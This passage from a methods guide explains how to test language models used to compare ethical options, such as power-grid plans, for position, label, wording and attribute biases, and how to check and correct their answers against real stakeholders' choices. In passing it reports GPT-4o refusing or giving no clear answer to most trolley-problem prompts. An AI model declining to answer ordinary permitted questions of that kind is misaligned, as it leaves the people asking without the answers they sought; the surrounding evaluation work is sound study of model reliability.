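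The analyst should also repeat some questions on another day. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) gave GPT-4o the trolley problem, asking whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o said yes in 30 per cent of 1,000 answers on 5 March 2026, but in 14 per cent of 100 answers nine days later, with the same prompt and model version. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters, which operate outside the model. A company that runs its comparisons over several weeks should include the same 20 or so test pairs in every batch, and save the "system fingerprint" that OpenAI returns to identify the set-up behind each answer.

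### Swapping the options

Several recent studies measured position bias by showing each pair in both orders. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, used pairs of answers to questions from chatbot users and existing tests. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, had eight leading models compare chatbot replies that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, used school reading texts and student essays. The rates look comparable but count different things:

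| Study | Model | Task | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Which answer is better | Pairs whose verdict did not reverse after a swap, with ties allowed | 76.2% |
| Feng and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | As above | As above | 25.3% |
| Ai and colleagues | Average of eight, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Which advertisement placement is better, on six measures | As above, with a tie required to stay a tie | 31.4% |
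| Brocai and Becker | GPT-5.4-mini | Which text is easier for students | Pairs where the model chose a different text after a swap | 20% |
| Brocai and Becker | Gemma 3 4B | As above | As above | 78% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini | Which answer is better | Tasks where most of 50 runs favoured "A", the answer shown first | 72% |

A model that answered at random would fail a swap test on 50 per cent of pairs if it had two possible answers, and on 67 per cent if it could also declare a tie and used all three answers equally often. Gemma 3 4B failed on 78 per cent, which is worse than random, because it nearly always picked whichever text came first. The most consistent of the eight models in the advertising study failed on 24.4 per cent of pairs.

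Yagubyan's 72 per cent is hard to interpret because the study used the same counts of "A" and "B" to measure both stability and position bias. If "A" meant whichever answer came first, then a model that always chose the better text would have looked unstable, because the order was random. If "A" meant one particular text, a majority for "A" could mean that the text was better.

All these studies compare pieces of writing, as does most of the literature on position bias, and none of the tasks involves judging which outcome is ethically preferable. A grid comparison may be easier because four numbers are much shorter than an essay, but weighing cost against coverage may be harder than spotting the simpler text. The hospital plans are more like the grid, and position had a large effect there. The company has to measure the rate on its own pairs.

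### Separating position from preference

Suppose a model compares plans A and B ten times in each order. It chooses A in 9 of 10 answers when A comes first, and in 6 of 10 when A comes second. The Bradley-Terry formula can include a position effect, b, which helps whichever plan comes first:

log-odds of choosing A when it comes first = g + b

log-odds of choosing A when it comes second = g − b

Here g is the utility gap between A and B. The observed log-odds are ln(9/1), or 2.20, and ln(6/4), or 0.41. Adding the two equations cancels b, and subtracting them cancels g:

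g = (2.20 + 0.41) / 2 = 1.30

b = (2.20 − 0.41) / 2 = 0.90

With no position effect, the model would choose A about 79 per cent of the time. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that both orders are necessary. With only one order, the data show the sum of the preference and the position effect, and no number of answers can separate them. (Their formula defines both quantities at half this size, so their figures for this example would be 0.65 and 0.45.)

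Twenty answers are too few to establish the effect, because the 95 per cent interval for b runs from about −0.3 to 2.1, which includes zero. With 100 answers in each order and the same percentages, the interval would run from 0.5 to 1.3.

The analyst can estimate position bias without showing every pair in both orders. Ai and colleagues pooled choices from many pairs and fitted one term for position and another for ties. A search with thousands of comparisons could do the same by randomising the order and showing each pair once. This halves the number of questions but assumes that the position effect is the same for every kind of question, which may not be true. In Brocai and Becker's study, when a swap changed GPT-5.4-mini's choice, the model had chosen whichever item came first in 97 per cent of cases for the reading texts but in only 3 per cent for the student essays. A position term estimated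 on one kind of question can therefore have the wrong sign for another.

A fixed order turns the position effect into a false preference. If the software always lists the cheaper plan first, a model with b = 0.90 will choose the cheaper of two equally good plans 71 per cent of the time. The fitted utility will include a preference for low cost that comes only from the order. On the scale fitted to the stakeholder's answers earlier, an effect of 0.90 is as large as an $11 million difference in cost. Asking more questions in the same order only makes the false preference look more certain. A search that always lists its current best plan first has a similar problem, because a new plan would have to be better by 0.90 to be chosen half the time.

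Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the position effect, because the model then always gives its most probable answer, and the order can change which answer that is. Suppose A is better than B by 0.50. A's log-odds are 1.40 when it comes first and −0.40 when it comes second, so the model chooses A in the first case and B in the second. In the example, the model always chooses the plan shown first when the gap is smaller than 0.90. Repeating the question in the same order would still show 100 per cent stability. The open-weight models in Brocai and Becker's study ran without randomness and still changed their choices when the order was swapped.

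At temperature zero, the analyst also can't measure the size of the preference, because a model that always gives the same answer has log-odds of plus or minus infinity. To estimate g and b, the analyst needs repeated answers at a higher temperature, or the probabilities that some services report for each answer.

### What averaging cannot repair

The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and average the results. In the example, A then gets 75 per cent of the choices, which corresponds to a gap of 1.10 rather than 1.30. Averaging removes the advantage of coming first but makes the preference look weaker than it is, so the analyst should fit the position term if the size of the gap matters.

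If a model answers purely by position, averaging over the two orders turns every pair into a tie. A tie is less misleading than a false preference, but the company learns nothing from it. Averaging also doesn't remove any bias towards a feature of the plans themselves, such as low cost, because the model will favour the cheaper plan in both orders.

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) averaged the results from both orders and set the temperature to zero. Models such as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash still agreed with experts on only 51 to 64 per cent of pairs of creative texts, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Some of the disagreement reflects differences in taste rather than model error, but swapping the order couldn't have revealed how low the agreement was.

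The order in which a prompt lists grades or criteria can also affect a model's judgements. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open-weight models grade texts on a five-point scale and rotated the order of the five grades in the prompt. A model with no position bias would choose the grade in each position 20 per cent of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the grade listed last 31 per cent of the time and the one listed first only 12 per cent, while GPT-OSS 20B leaned towards the first. When a prompt asked for grades on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also changed the grades.

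Swapping the plans in a grid prompt still leaves cost above coverage every time. The analyst should also shuffle the measurements, using the same order for both plans in a pair. A few random orders are probably enough. For the models that benefited from averaging across orders, Xu and colleagues found that 3 orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that 10 gave.

### Relabelling the options

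Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50,000 Moral Machine-style dilemmas. With the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2", it chose Case 1 in 53 per cent of its valid answers. When the labels became "(A)" and "(B)", it nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. Almost all of its apparent moral preferences, such as sparing men rather than women and the fit rather than the unfit, reversed.

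Oh and Demberg checked earlier research comparing the moral preferences of language models with people's. In that research's data, the features of the potential victims were unevenly spread across the two case labels. If the cases that spare young people more often carry the label "Case 1", a model that favours that label will seem to prefer sparing the young. After Oh and Demberg balanced the data, some models no longer showed a clear preference on several of the features. They also found that small changes to the prompt could shift the preferences of every model they tested.

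The model answers the grid prompt with "1" or "2". An analyst can test the labels separately from the order by keeping the plans in the same order but swapping their labels, so that the first is "2" and the second is "1". If the choice follows the number rather than the plan, the labels are biasing it. Random letters, such as those Chawla and colleagues used, spread this effect over the options, as random ordering does for the effect of order.

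### Rewording the criterion

Even GPT-4o, the model in most of SEED-SET's tests, can give very different moral answers to similar questions. Himmelreich tried four wordings of the trolley problem, and of a variant in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a footbridge. Each figure here comes from 100 answers:

| Wording | GPT-4o says yes to pulling the lever | GPT-4o-mini says yes to pushing the person |
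|---|---|---|
| "Should I…?", naming the dilemma | 14% | 7% |
| Same, with "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14% | 0% |
| "Should I…?", describing the dilemma in full | 100% | 0% |
| "Is it morally permissible…?" | 99% | 92% |

GPT-4o answered yes 14 per cent of the time and no 17 per cent, and in the other 69 per cent it refused or gave no clear answer. Its low rate of yes answers therefore did not reflect a moral objection to pulling the lever. An analyst who discarded the refusals and unclear answers would conclude that GPT-4o was almost evenly split, when under other wordings it answered yes nearly every time. Refusals should therefore be included in the results. In a grid study they might cluster on the most serious pairs, such as those that leave a hospital without power, and dropping the refusals would then bias the fitted utility.

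Someone can believe that pushing the person is permissible without believing that one should do it, so GPT-4o-mini's jump from 7 to 92 per cent might not be a contradiction, although Himmelreich treats the wordings as equivalent. GPT-4o's jump from 14 to 100 per cent is clearer evidence of a problem, because the question remained "Should I pull the lever?" and only the description changed.

The wording of the criterion in the grid needs the same care. "Fairer", "ethically preferable" and "acceptable" mean different things, so a model may be right to give different answers for each. Before the test, the stakeholder should read four or five versions of the criterion and confirm that they all express what she means. The analyst then runs the model with each version on the same pairs and compares the majority answers. In Yagubyan's study, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority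 answer in 25 per cent of the cases tested. SEED-SET's prompt tests could have missed this kind of change.

If the model's answers for a pair differ between versions, averaging them is a poor solution, because one version may be unclear. The stakeholder can compare that pair herself, and her answer will often show which phrase the model interpreted differently.

### Reversing the question

A model comparing two plans should give opposite answers when asked which is better and which is worse. If it picks plan A both times, its answer doesn't depend on which question it was asked. Himmelreich found an extreme case in GPT-4o-mini, which said "yes" to the trolley question even after the prompt swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

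Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, studied two such biases. One is omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would do more good, and the other is a tendency to answer "no" whatever the question. They compared several models with a representative US sample of 285 people on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of the group. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*.

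In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. A second study, with 474 people, found the same omission bias. It also found that most of the models, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip depending on how the question was phrased. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

An analyst can measure the pull towards "no" by asking two opposite questions about the same decision, such as "Should the company move a generator to the neglected district?" and "Should the company leave the generator where it is?" Suppose the model says yes to the first in 20 per cent of answers and to the second in 40 per cent, and otherwise says no. It then supports the move 20 per cent of the time under the first wording and 60 per cent under the second, with log-odds of −1.39 and 0.41. As with position,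 half the difference (0.90) is the pull towards "no", and the average (−0.49) is the model's leaning against the move.

That leaning could be omission bias or a judgment that moving the generator is a bad idea. To find out which, the analyst can describe the same two outcomes with the generator already in the neglected district, so that keeping it there requires no action. If the model now favours keeping it there, it is probably favouring inaction rather than a particular outcome.

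A comparison between two new plans avoids both biases, because neither plan is the existing one and the answer isn't yes or no. This is a good reason to keep the pairwise format. Omission bias can return if the prompt describes one plan as the current grid, and the bias towards "no" can return if the question is "Is plan A fairer than plan B?"

Cheung and colleagues also traced where the biases came from. According to Dolan, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the basic model, one that its developer trained further as a chatbot, and one that researchers trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version had strong omission and "no" biases. The four models in the first study are about two years old, and training methods have changed, so a company should test the model it plans to use instead of assuming it shares their biases.

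On the problems about self-interest, the models' answers were more altruistic than the people's. A model that imitates a grid customer might therefore overstate the customer's willingness to pay for other people's electricity. None of the six tests would detect this, because the model could overstate it equally under every wording.

### Changing irrelevant details

To test for attribute bias, the analyst changes a fact that the criterion excludes, such as a district's main religion, and keeps the cost and coverage the same. The stakeholder decides which facts to exclude. On the grid, a district's name should make no difference, but its poverty may be the main reason to serve it.

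This test is reliable only if the analyst has already balanced positions and labels. Without this balancing, Llama 2's apparent preference for sparing men would have looked like attribute bias, but changing the labels reversed the preference, whereas a real attribute bias would have remained.

Bias is easiest to detect when the two plans being compared are close in utility. Suppose a district's name adds 0.40 to the utility of serving it. The name raises the share of choices for the plan that serves the district from 50 to 60 per cent if the plans are otherwise equally good, but only from 95 to 97 per cent if that plan is already better by 3. Even with close pairs, the analyst needs several hundred answers, because with 400 for each version of the name, a difference of up to about 7 percentage points could be due to chance.

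Changing one detail at a time can also miss biases that appear only when details are combined. A model might treat rural districts and immigrant districts fairly but treat rural immigrant districts worse. The test should include some combinations, chosen in advance so that the analyst doesn't pick out the most striking of many chance differences.

The simplest protection is to leave the detail out of the prompt. If the prompt contains only cost and coverage, a district's name can't affect the answer. The company loses this protection when it wants the model to consider a written description, for example because the stakeholder cares about past neglect.

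### When the criterion opposes the model's own leaning

A model may pass all six tests and still have a consistent bias of its own. This does no harm if the model sets the bias aside when it conflicts with the criterion, but agreement between the model and the criterion can't show that it would. For example, if a model already prefers wider coverage, its answers will closely match a criterion that puts coverage first, whether or not it has followed the instruction.

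The analyst can test for bias by giving the model opposite criteria. Suppose a model chooses the wider-reaching of two plans in 95 per cent of answers when told to put coverage first, and in 20 per cent when told to put cost first. The log-odds of choosing that plan are 2.94 and −1.39. Half the difference, 2.17, is the effect of the criterion, and the average, 0.78, is the model's remaining bias towards coverage. This assumes that the criteria are equally strong and that the pair offers an even trade-off between them, so the calculation needs many pairs.

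SEED-SET's test with two stakeholders showed that the criterion had some effect on GPT-4o, but not how much of the model's own leaning remained.

Evidence from newer models suggests that a leaning can persist when it should change. In the study by Ai and colleagues, people preferred unlabelled advertisements late in the reply and labelled ones at the end, after the reply. With one exception, the eight models favoured the end position in both conditions. On a scale where four equally popular positions would each score 0.25, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the end position 0.69 without the label and 0.85 with it, compared with 0.28 and 0.36 among people. The prompt did not tell the models to oppose their own leaning, so this is only indirect evidence about the effect of a written criterion.

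Giving a model written criteria does not reliably make it agree more with the people who would use those criteria. Chen and colleagues found that detailed criteria raised GPT-5.2's agreement with experts on one set of research reports from 47 to 71 per cent, but lowered its agreement on the content of scientific surveys from 33 to 20 per cent. Feng and colleagues found that models were about 16 per cent less inconsistent between the two orders when they first wrote their own criteria. This would be risky for the grid, since the model might consistently apply criteria for fairness that differ from the stakeholder's.

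If the leaning is large, the company can correct for it in the fitted utility, try another model or train one on people's choices. Ai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on the advertising comparisons. Its accuracy on new pairs without labels rose from 37 to 56 per cent, higher than that of any of the eight larger models. The training needed thousands of human judgments, which a grid study with 20 stakeholders might not have.

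### Whether mistakes on close pairs matter

Brocai and Becker argue that tests like these can make a good comparator look bad, because most inconsistent answers concern options of nearly equal quality and have little effect on the overall ranking. In the Bradley-Terry model, if the utility gap between two options is 3, the comparator is about 20 times as likely to choose the better option as the worse one, so choosing the worse one is strong evidence of a mistake. If the gap is 0.2, the comparator is only 1.2 times as likely to choose the better option, so neither choice is surprising.

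They first tested this argument by simulating comparators that all agreed with people on exactly 60 per cent of pairs. Some made more of their mistakes on close pairs and others on pairs far apart. The final ranking was worse when more of the mistakes were on far-apart pairs. A single figure for agreement or position bias would not have shown this difference.

The researchers then asked six real models to compare 200 reading texts and 200 student essays, showing every pair in both orders. On the reading texts, GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text in both orders for 66 per cent of the closest quarter of pairs and 96 per cent of the quarter that were furthest apart. Gemma 3 4B was consistent on only 22 per cent of all pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78 per cent, but their rankings matched people's almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across the 12 combinations of model and text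 collection, the accuracy of the ranking correlated at 0.90 with consistency on far-apart pairs, but at only 0.25 with consistency on close pairs. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that 12 points are too few to rule out a moderate link for close pairs.

Other studies support the first part of the argument. Feng and colleagues found that models were roughly three times as inconsistent when the answers were close in quality, and Oh and Demberg report that accuracy stayed high across prompts when a case involved no moral dilemma. People also waver most on close pairs, so a comparator that never wavered on them would not copy people faithfully.

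A good overall ranking may be the wrong goal for an ethical comparator, though. Suppose a model sorts a hundred grid plans into the right groups of ten but orders the plans within each group at random. Its ranking would have a correlation of about 0.99 with the correct one, but it would put the best plan first only one time in ten. The company can reject a plan that costs more and reaches fewer people without help, but it needs help choosing among the last few plans, which are likely to be close.

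Brocai and Becker's reassurance also depends on the mistakes being random, so that they average out. They showed every pair in both orders, which turned most of the position bias into ties. With a fixed order, that bias would have pushed the close pairs in one direction. A model's bias towards one kind of plan has this effect in any order. Suppose a model adds 0.40 to the utility of the cheaper plan. If the wider-reaching plan is better by 3, the model chooses it 93 per cent of the time instead of 95. If it is better by only 0.2, the model chooses it 45 per cent of the time instead of 55, so the majority answer is wrong.

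A leaning of that size would also distort the trade-off that the company is trying to learn. The stakeholder's earlier answers implied that she would prefer the 80 per cent plan to plan B as long as it cost less than about $69 million. The model's answers would imply a limit of about $64 million, even though its overall ranking might be nearly perfect. Active selection makes the problem worse because it often chooses pairs whose answers are hard to predict.

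People in the districts could fairly object if the order of two lines in a prompt decided which of two close plans the company builds. They still care which one it builds, whereas two equally readable texts may be nearly interchangeable.

Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more as models improve and tasks get harder. Their argument still holds for a first sift, in which the company only wants to discard poor plans. A model that is consistent on far-apart pairs is good enough for that, even if it fails many swap tests on close ones. To estimate a trade-off or choose among the finalists, the company should report the results for close pairs separately and treat any answer that changes with the order as undecided. The stakeholder should answer the undecided pairs herself, because she may have a clear preference. Brocai and Becker found that models treated some pairs as close when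 people had ranked them far apart.

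## Checking the model's choices against the stakeholders' own

A language model can pass every bias test and still misrepresent the stakeholder, because those tests only compare the model's answers with each other. Her answers put the value of ten more points of coverage at about $11.4 million. Suppose a model's answers put it at $3 million. The model will choose plan B ($40 million, 55 per cent) over plan A ($50 million, 80 per cent) every time, in either order and under every wording, although she chooses A 8 times out of 10. The analyst has to give both the same pairs and compare their choices to find this error.

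### Comparisons with real people

*Who Gets the Kidney?* comes closest to the grid problem, because it compares models with people on pairwise ethical choices. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3 per cent of their answers to 14 pairs. The eight models did so in only 0.2 to 6.2 per cent, so they showed much less disagreement than people did. On pairs that Boerstler and colleagues had designed to be uncontroversial, the models agreed with nearly everyone. On several of the controversial pairs, most models favoured the patient most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours, and less to time on the waiting list.

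A single agreement figure can hide this pattern. Suppose four in five sampled pairs are clear, and a model matches people on 99 per cent of the clear pairs and 45 per cent of the close ones. It scores 88 per cent overall, even though it does worse than chance on the close pairs, where the company needs help.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) covers far more models, 52 in all, and compares their choices with those of people who took the Moral Machine survey. For each model, the researchers estimated how strongly features such as a potential victim's age affected the choice, then measured how far those estimates were from the human averages. Many models exaggerated some human preferences. Larger open models tended to be closer to people, but newer versions of a model were not reliably closer than older ones, so a company should repeat its own check after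 every model update.

That comparison averages people's choices across many countries, so a model could match the average and still disagree with the people on one grid. Some of the measured distance may also come from the labels on the cases, if the data have the same imbalance that Oh and Demberg found in earlier work of this kind.

Training a model on people's own choices makes its choices match theirs more often. The kidney researchers trained four small open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen 3 14B, rose from 58 to 77 per cent. But a decision tree fitted to the same data reached 78 per cent, so a company that already has thousands of human choices about four measurements may not need a language model. More than 60 per cent of the trained models' coin flips came on questions where the person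 had made a definite choice.

### Proxies for simulated people

Studies of allocation often reach more optimistic conclusions, but many involve no real participants. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a student describes her course preferences once, in ordinary language, and a language model then answers about 300 comparisons between timetables as her proxy. The students were simulated, with mistakes modelled on those real students made in a laboratory study. Llama 3.1 8B turned each simulated student's numerical preferences into the written description that the proxy read.

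The proxies answered 72 to 75 per cent of comparisons correctly. In the main test, the timetables that students received were worth 19.3 per cent more to them than those based on their initial reports alone. In the simulation, every course had unlimited seats, so students did not compete for places.

A proxy that is wrong more than a quarter of the time can still help if its mistakes are random. Soumalias and colleagues tested this with artificial proxies that made independent mistakes. At 60 per cent accuracy the timetables were 4 per cent better than the baseline, but at 55 per cent they were 14 per cent worse. This result doesn't extend to a model that always undervalues coverage, because its mistakes are not independent. The researchers also found that accuracy could fall when a comparison depended on numerical trade-offs, as every grid comparison does.

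*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) studies auctions in which people bid for bundles of goods. One language model acted as the bidder's proxy, and another played the bidder from a short description, such as a man who likes only red fruit and has a budget of $7. The best proxy reached nearly efficient outcomes with up to five times fewer questions than a standard method. Huang and colleagues support the simulation by showing that different models, given the same description, assign similar values to the bundles. This agreement makes the experiment repeatable, but the models could share an interpretation that the person described would reject.

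These two studies show that a proxy can recover preferences from a model's description of them. But a real resident may leave out her main concern because she thinks it is obvious, or may not know how she would trade off her concerns until she sees two plans. Soumalias and colleagues expect careful study before anyone uses such a system, and note that universities adopted the existing course-allocation mechanism after careful testing.

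### Imitating individuals and groups

The best results for imitation come from models that have a lot of information about particular individuals. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews two examples. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 people in depth and used the interviews to simulate each person. The simulations predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. With 2,058 participants, Toubia and colleagues reached 88 per cent on economics experiments.

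Models can also reproduce many published findings. Across 156 experiments that Cui and colleagues examined, models matched the direction and significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant among people. On socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, the replication rate fell from 77 to 42 per cent.

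A model given only the group a person belongs to tends to make the group's members too similar. In the General Social Survey, political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, and the rest is variation among people with the same politics. In the models that *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested, political views explained 60 to 69 per cent. For confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation among people, but as much as 67 per cent in a model.

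The same error can thus exaggerate the differences between groups and flatten the differences within them. On the grid, a model that imitates residents of a neglected district might always choose the wider-reaching plan, even though some real residents worry more about their bills. Hullman and colleagues also cite evidence that when a model answers as a member of a group, its answers can be closer to what outsiders expect of the group than to what its members say. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports a crude example, in which models tended to switch language when they played Hispanic people, as if Hispanic people were foreigners.

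Other evidence points to flattening between groups as well. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that simulated answers were often very similar for groups whose real answers differed substantially. That study used many kinds of groups and included some tasks with little connection to identity, such as rating the look of websites. Models may have strong stereotypes about political groups and little information about how most other groups differ, but the two studies are too different to establish this.

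The errors are also uneven. In *SimBench* (2025), accuracy fell by 9.9 points when models imitated groups defined by religious practice and by 5.0 points for political groups, but by only 1.2 points for gender and 1.5 for age. The researchers chose questions on which groups differed most, so the usual loss is probably smaller. A company that has no answers from a remote district cannot check how well a model imitates the people there, although some scholars have proposed using models to study small or hard-to-reach groups.

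### The highest score to expect

If a stakeholder gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time, as participants did on the controversial kidney pairs, a model that always predicts that answer will match 86 per cent of her answers. If she answered the same pair twice, her two answers would agree only about 76 per cent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). A model that shares her usual answer but gives it only 90 per cent of the time would match 79 per cent of her answers. Taking the majority answer from several runs of the model would bring that figure closer to 86.

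The two ceilings matter when someone reports a score "relative to human consistency". Park and colleagues divided the simulation's accuracy by people's agreement with their own earlier answers. On a grid pair where a stakeholder's agreement with herself was 76 per cent, a relative score of 85 per cent would mean matching 65 per cent of her answers, while guessing would match 50 per cent. A perfect predictor of her usual answer would get a relative score of 113 per cent. The analyst should therefore report the raw agreement, the ceiling and the score of a simple rule such as "choose the plan with more coverage".

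The ceiling also depends on how many of the pairs are close. If half are clear pairs with 99 per cent stability and half are close pairs with 86 per cent, the ceiling is about 92 per cent. A score of 80 per cent would leave plenty of room for improvement on that mixture but very little on the close pairs alone.

If one answer has to represent everyone in a group, the group's ceiling is lower than its members' ceilings. In the earlier example of 70 customers and 30 residents, the ceiling for a single answer is 66 per cent. A model that reaches it by always choosing the cheaper plan matches 90 per cent of the customers' answers but only 10 per cent of the residents'.

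### Drawing a human reference sample

A human reference sample consists of comparisons that the stakeholders answer themselves. Online workers can't take their place, because the aim is to check whether the model represents the people on this grid. The company should recruit enough people from each group to report each group's results separately. An agreement rate of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 100 answers from a group, and about 5.5 with 200.

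The pairs should come from the plans the model will compare. If the company is choosing among plans that cost $40 million to $65 million, agreement on a $90 million plan is of little use. The analyst can draw additional close pairs, but should use the utilities fitted to each group's own answers to decide which pairs are close. The analyst needs to record each pair's chance of selection, because any later correction depends on it.

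New plans from the simulator have another advantage over famous dilemmas, because a model's training data may include those dilemmas and people's answers to them. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with human participants, and only one of those studies tested predictions on new scenarios.

People and the model should get the same measurements, and both should be able to answer "equally good" or "cannot decide" before making a forced choice. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a survey records only forced choices and 60 per cent of them favour plan A, almost any share of true ties would fit the data. A model that confidently picks A could then appear to match people who thought the plans were equal.

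The analyst should split the sample at random before adjusting anything. The analyst can use one half to choose the prompt and the model, and should leave the other half unused until the final test. Otherwise the analyst will tend to pick the prompt that happens to suit these answers, and the reported agreement will be too high.

### Tests for replacing people

Formal tests exist for deciding whether a model may replace annotators, the people who label data. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each annotator in turn, checking whether it matches the remaining annotators about as well as that person does, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. Under this test, replacement is justified if the model passes the comparison for at least half of the annotators.

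That standard can be reasonable when the annotators are all trying to find the same correct label, but it can fail badly when stakeholders are divided. Suppose the panel has 14 customers and 6 residents who behave as in the example above, and the model always chooses the cheaper plan. When a customer is left out, the model matches the rest of the panel 65 per cent of the time, and the customer matches it 62 per cent of the time. When a resident is left out, the figures are 69 and 35 per cent. With enough answers, the model would beat all 20 people even though it never gives the residents' usual answer.

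*AltRA-Test* (2026) is more flexible, because different people can answer different pairs. It tests whether agreement within a mixed panel of people and a model is at most slightly lower than agreement within an all-human panel, and about 100 items are often enough. The researchers recommend separate tests for groups with different perspectives. They say the result needs to be reported with the level of human agreement, since a model can pass easily when people hardly agree. They also warn that the test cannot detect errors that the model shares with people.

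### Correcting the model's answers

Even a high agreement rate doesn't make it safe to treat the model's answers as the stakeholders'. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which labels were 90 per cent accurate. An analysis that used them without correction was off by about 30 per cent, and its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. This happens because a model's mistakes can be related to what is being studied, for example if it errs mainly on plans that help remote districts.

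*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) presents a way to use the model's answers and correct them with people's answers. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) apply the idea to studies of human behaviour, treating people's responses as the gold standard and a model's predictions as extra observations that may be informative.

Suppose a model compares 2,000 random pairs of grid plans and chooses the more equitable plan in 70 per cent of them. People and the model both answer another 200 pairs from the same pool. On these, the model chooses the equitable plan in 70 per cent and people in 62 per cent. The corrected estimate is

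model's share on the 2,000 + (people's share on the 200 − model's share on the 200)

= 70 + (62 − 70) = 62 per cent

Here the result equals the people's own figure, because the model's share was the same in both sets. If the model had chosen the equitable plan in 72 per cent of the 200, that would suggest the 200 happened to be a little more favourable to such plans than the pool. The corrected estimate would then be 70 + (62 − 72) = 60 per cent.

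The benefit is a more precise estimate. With people's answers alone, the variance of the 62 per cent figure is

0.62 × 0.38 / 200 = 0.001178

The corrected estimate has two sources of error, the measured gap between people and the model, and the model's share on the 2,000 pairs. If they agree on 80 per cent of pairs, the gap is zero for those pairs and plus or minus one for the other 20 per cent, with an average of −0.08. The variance is therefore

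(0.20 − 0.08²) / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 2,000 = 0.001073

With the model's help, the 200 human answers give an estimate as precise as about 220 human answers would alone (200 × 0.001178 / 0.001073). At 90 per cent agreement, the variance falls to 0.000573 and the equivalent number rises to about 410. The 95 per cent interval around the estimate narrows from 6.7 points on each side to 6.4 in the first case and 4.7 in the second.

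This version gives the model's answers full weight, which can do harm. *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the model's part of the correction by a number, λ, and chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise. A λ of zero ignores the model, and a λ of 1 gives the calculation above. In the example, the best values produce these results:

| Agreement | 200 answers are worth, with λ = 1 | Best λ | 200 answers are worth, with the best λ |
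|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 185 | 0.46 | 250 |
| 80% | 220 | 0.55 | 280 |
| 90% | 410 | 0.76 | 465 |

The first row shows how much agreement a second answer from the same person would achieve on close pairs. Even with that much agreement, giving the model's answers full weight makes the estimate worse than using people alone. In practice the analyst has to estimate λ from the same 200 answers, so the real gain will be slightly smaller.

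Gains in published work have been modest. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 model predictions, which made the human sample worth at most 11,275 human decisions. In two large social surveys, with 100 human answers each, the improvement was up to 14 per cent. Adding more model answers helps only up to a limit, because the correction still depends on the human sample. In the grid example with λ = 1 and 80 per cent agreement, an infinite number of model answers would make the 200 human answers worth only about 243.

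The calculation also assumes that the 200 human answers are independent. If 20 stakeholders answer ten pairs each, one person's strong views affect ten answers. With a correlation of 0.1 between answers by the same person, 200 answers carry about as much information as 105 independent ones, before counting any gain from the model's answers. The analyst should calculate the uncertainty by resampling stakeholders, each with all their answers, rather than single answers.

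The same approach can correct a fitted utility. The weighted sum fitted earlier is a logistic regression, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* covers, so the company can correct the estimated price of coverage as well as the share of equitable choices. Both corrections apply to overall quantities, so they don't show which of the 2,000 answers were wrong.

### When the pairs are not random

Active selection breaks the simple correction, because the pairs that people answer are then unusually hard or informative. Suppose the pool contains 400 close pairs and 1,600 clear ones, and people answer 100 of each. The model favours the equitable plan 20 percentage points more often than people do on close pairs and 2 points more often on clear pairs. The plain average of the two errors is 11 points, which would reduce the model's 70 per cent to 59. But close pairs make up only a fifth of the pool,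 so the right correction is

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.6 points

and the corrected share is 64.4 per cent. In effect, each human answer about a close pair stands for 4 pairs and each answer about a clear pair for 16. Hullman and colleagues describe a general version of this method, which weights every human answer by the inverse of its pair's chance of selection.

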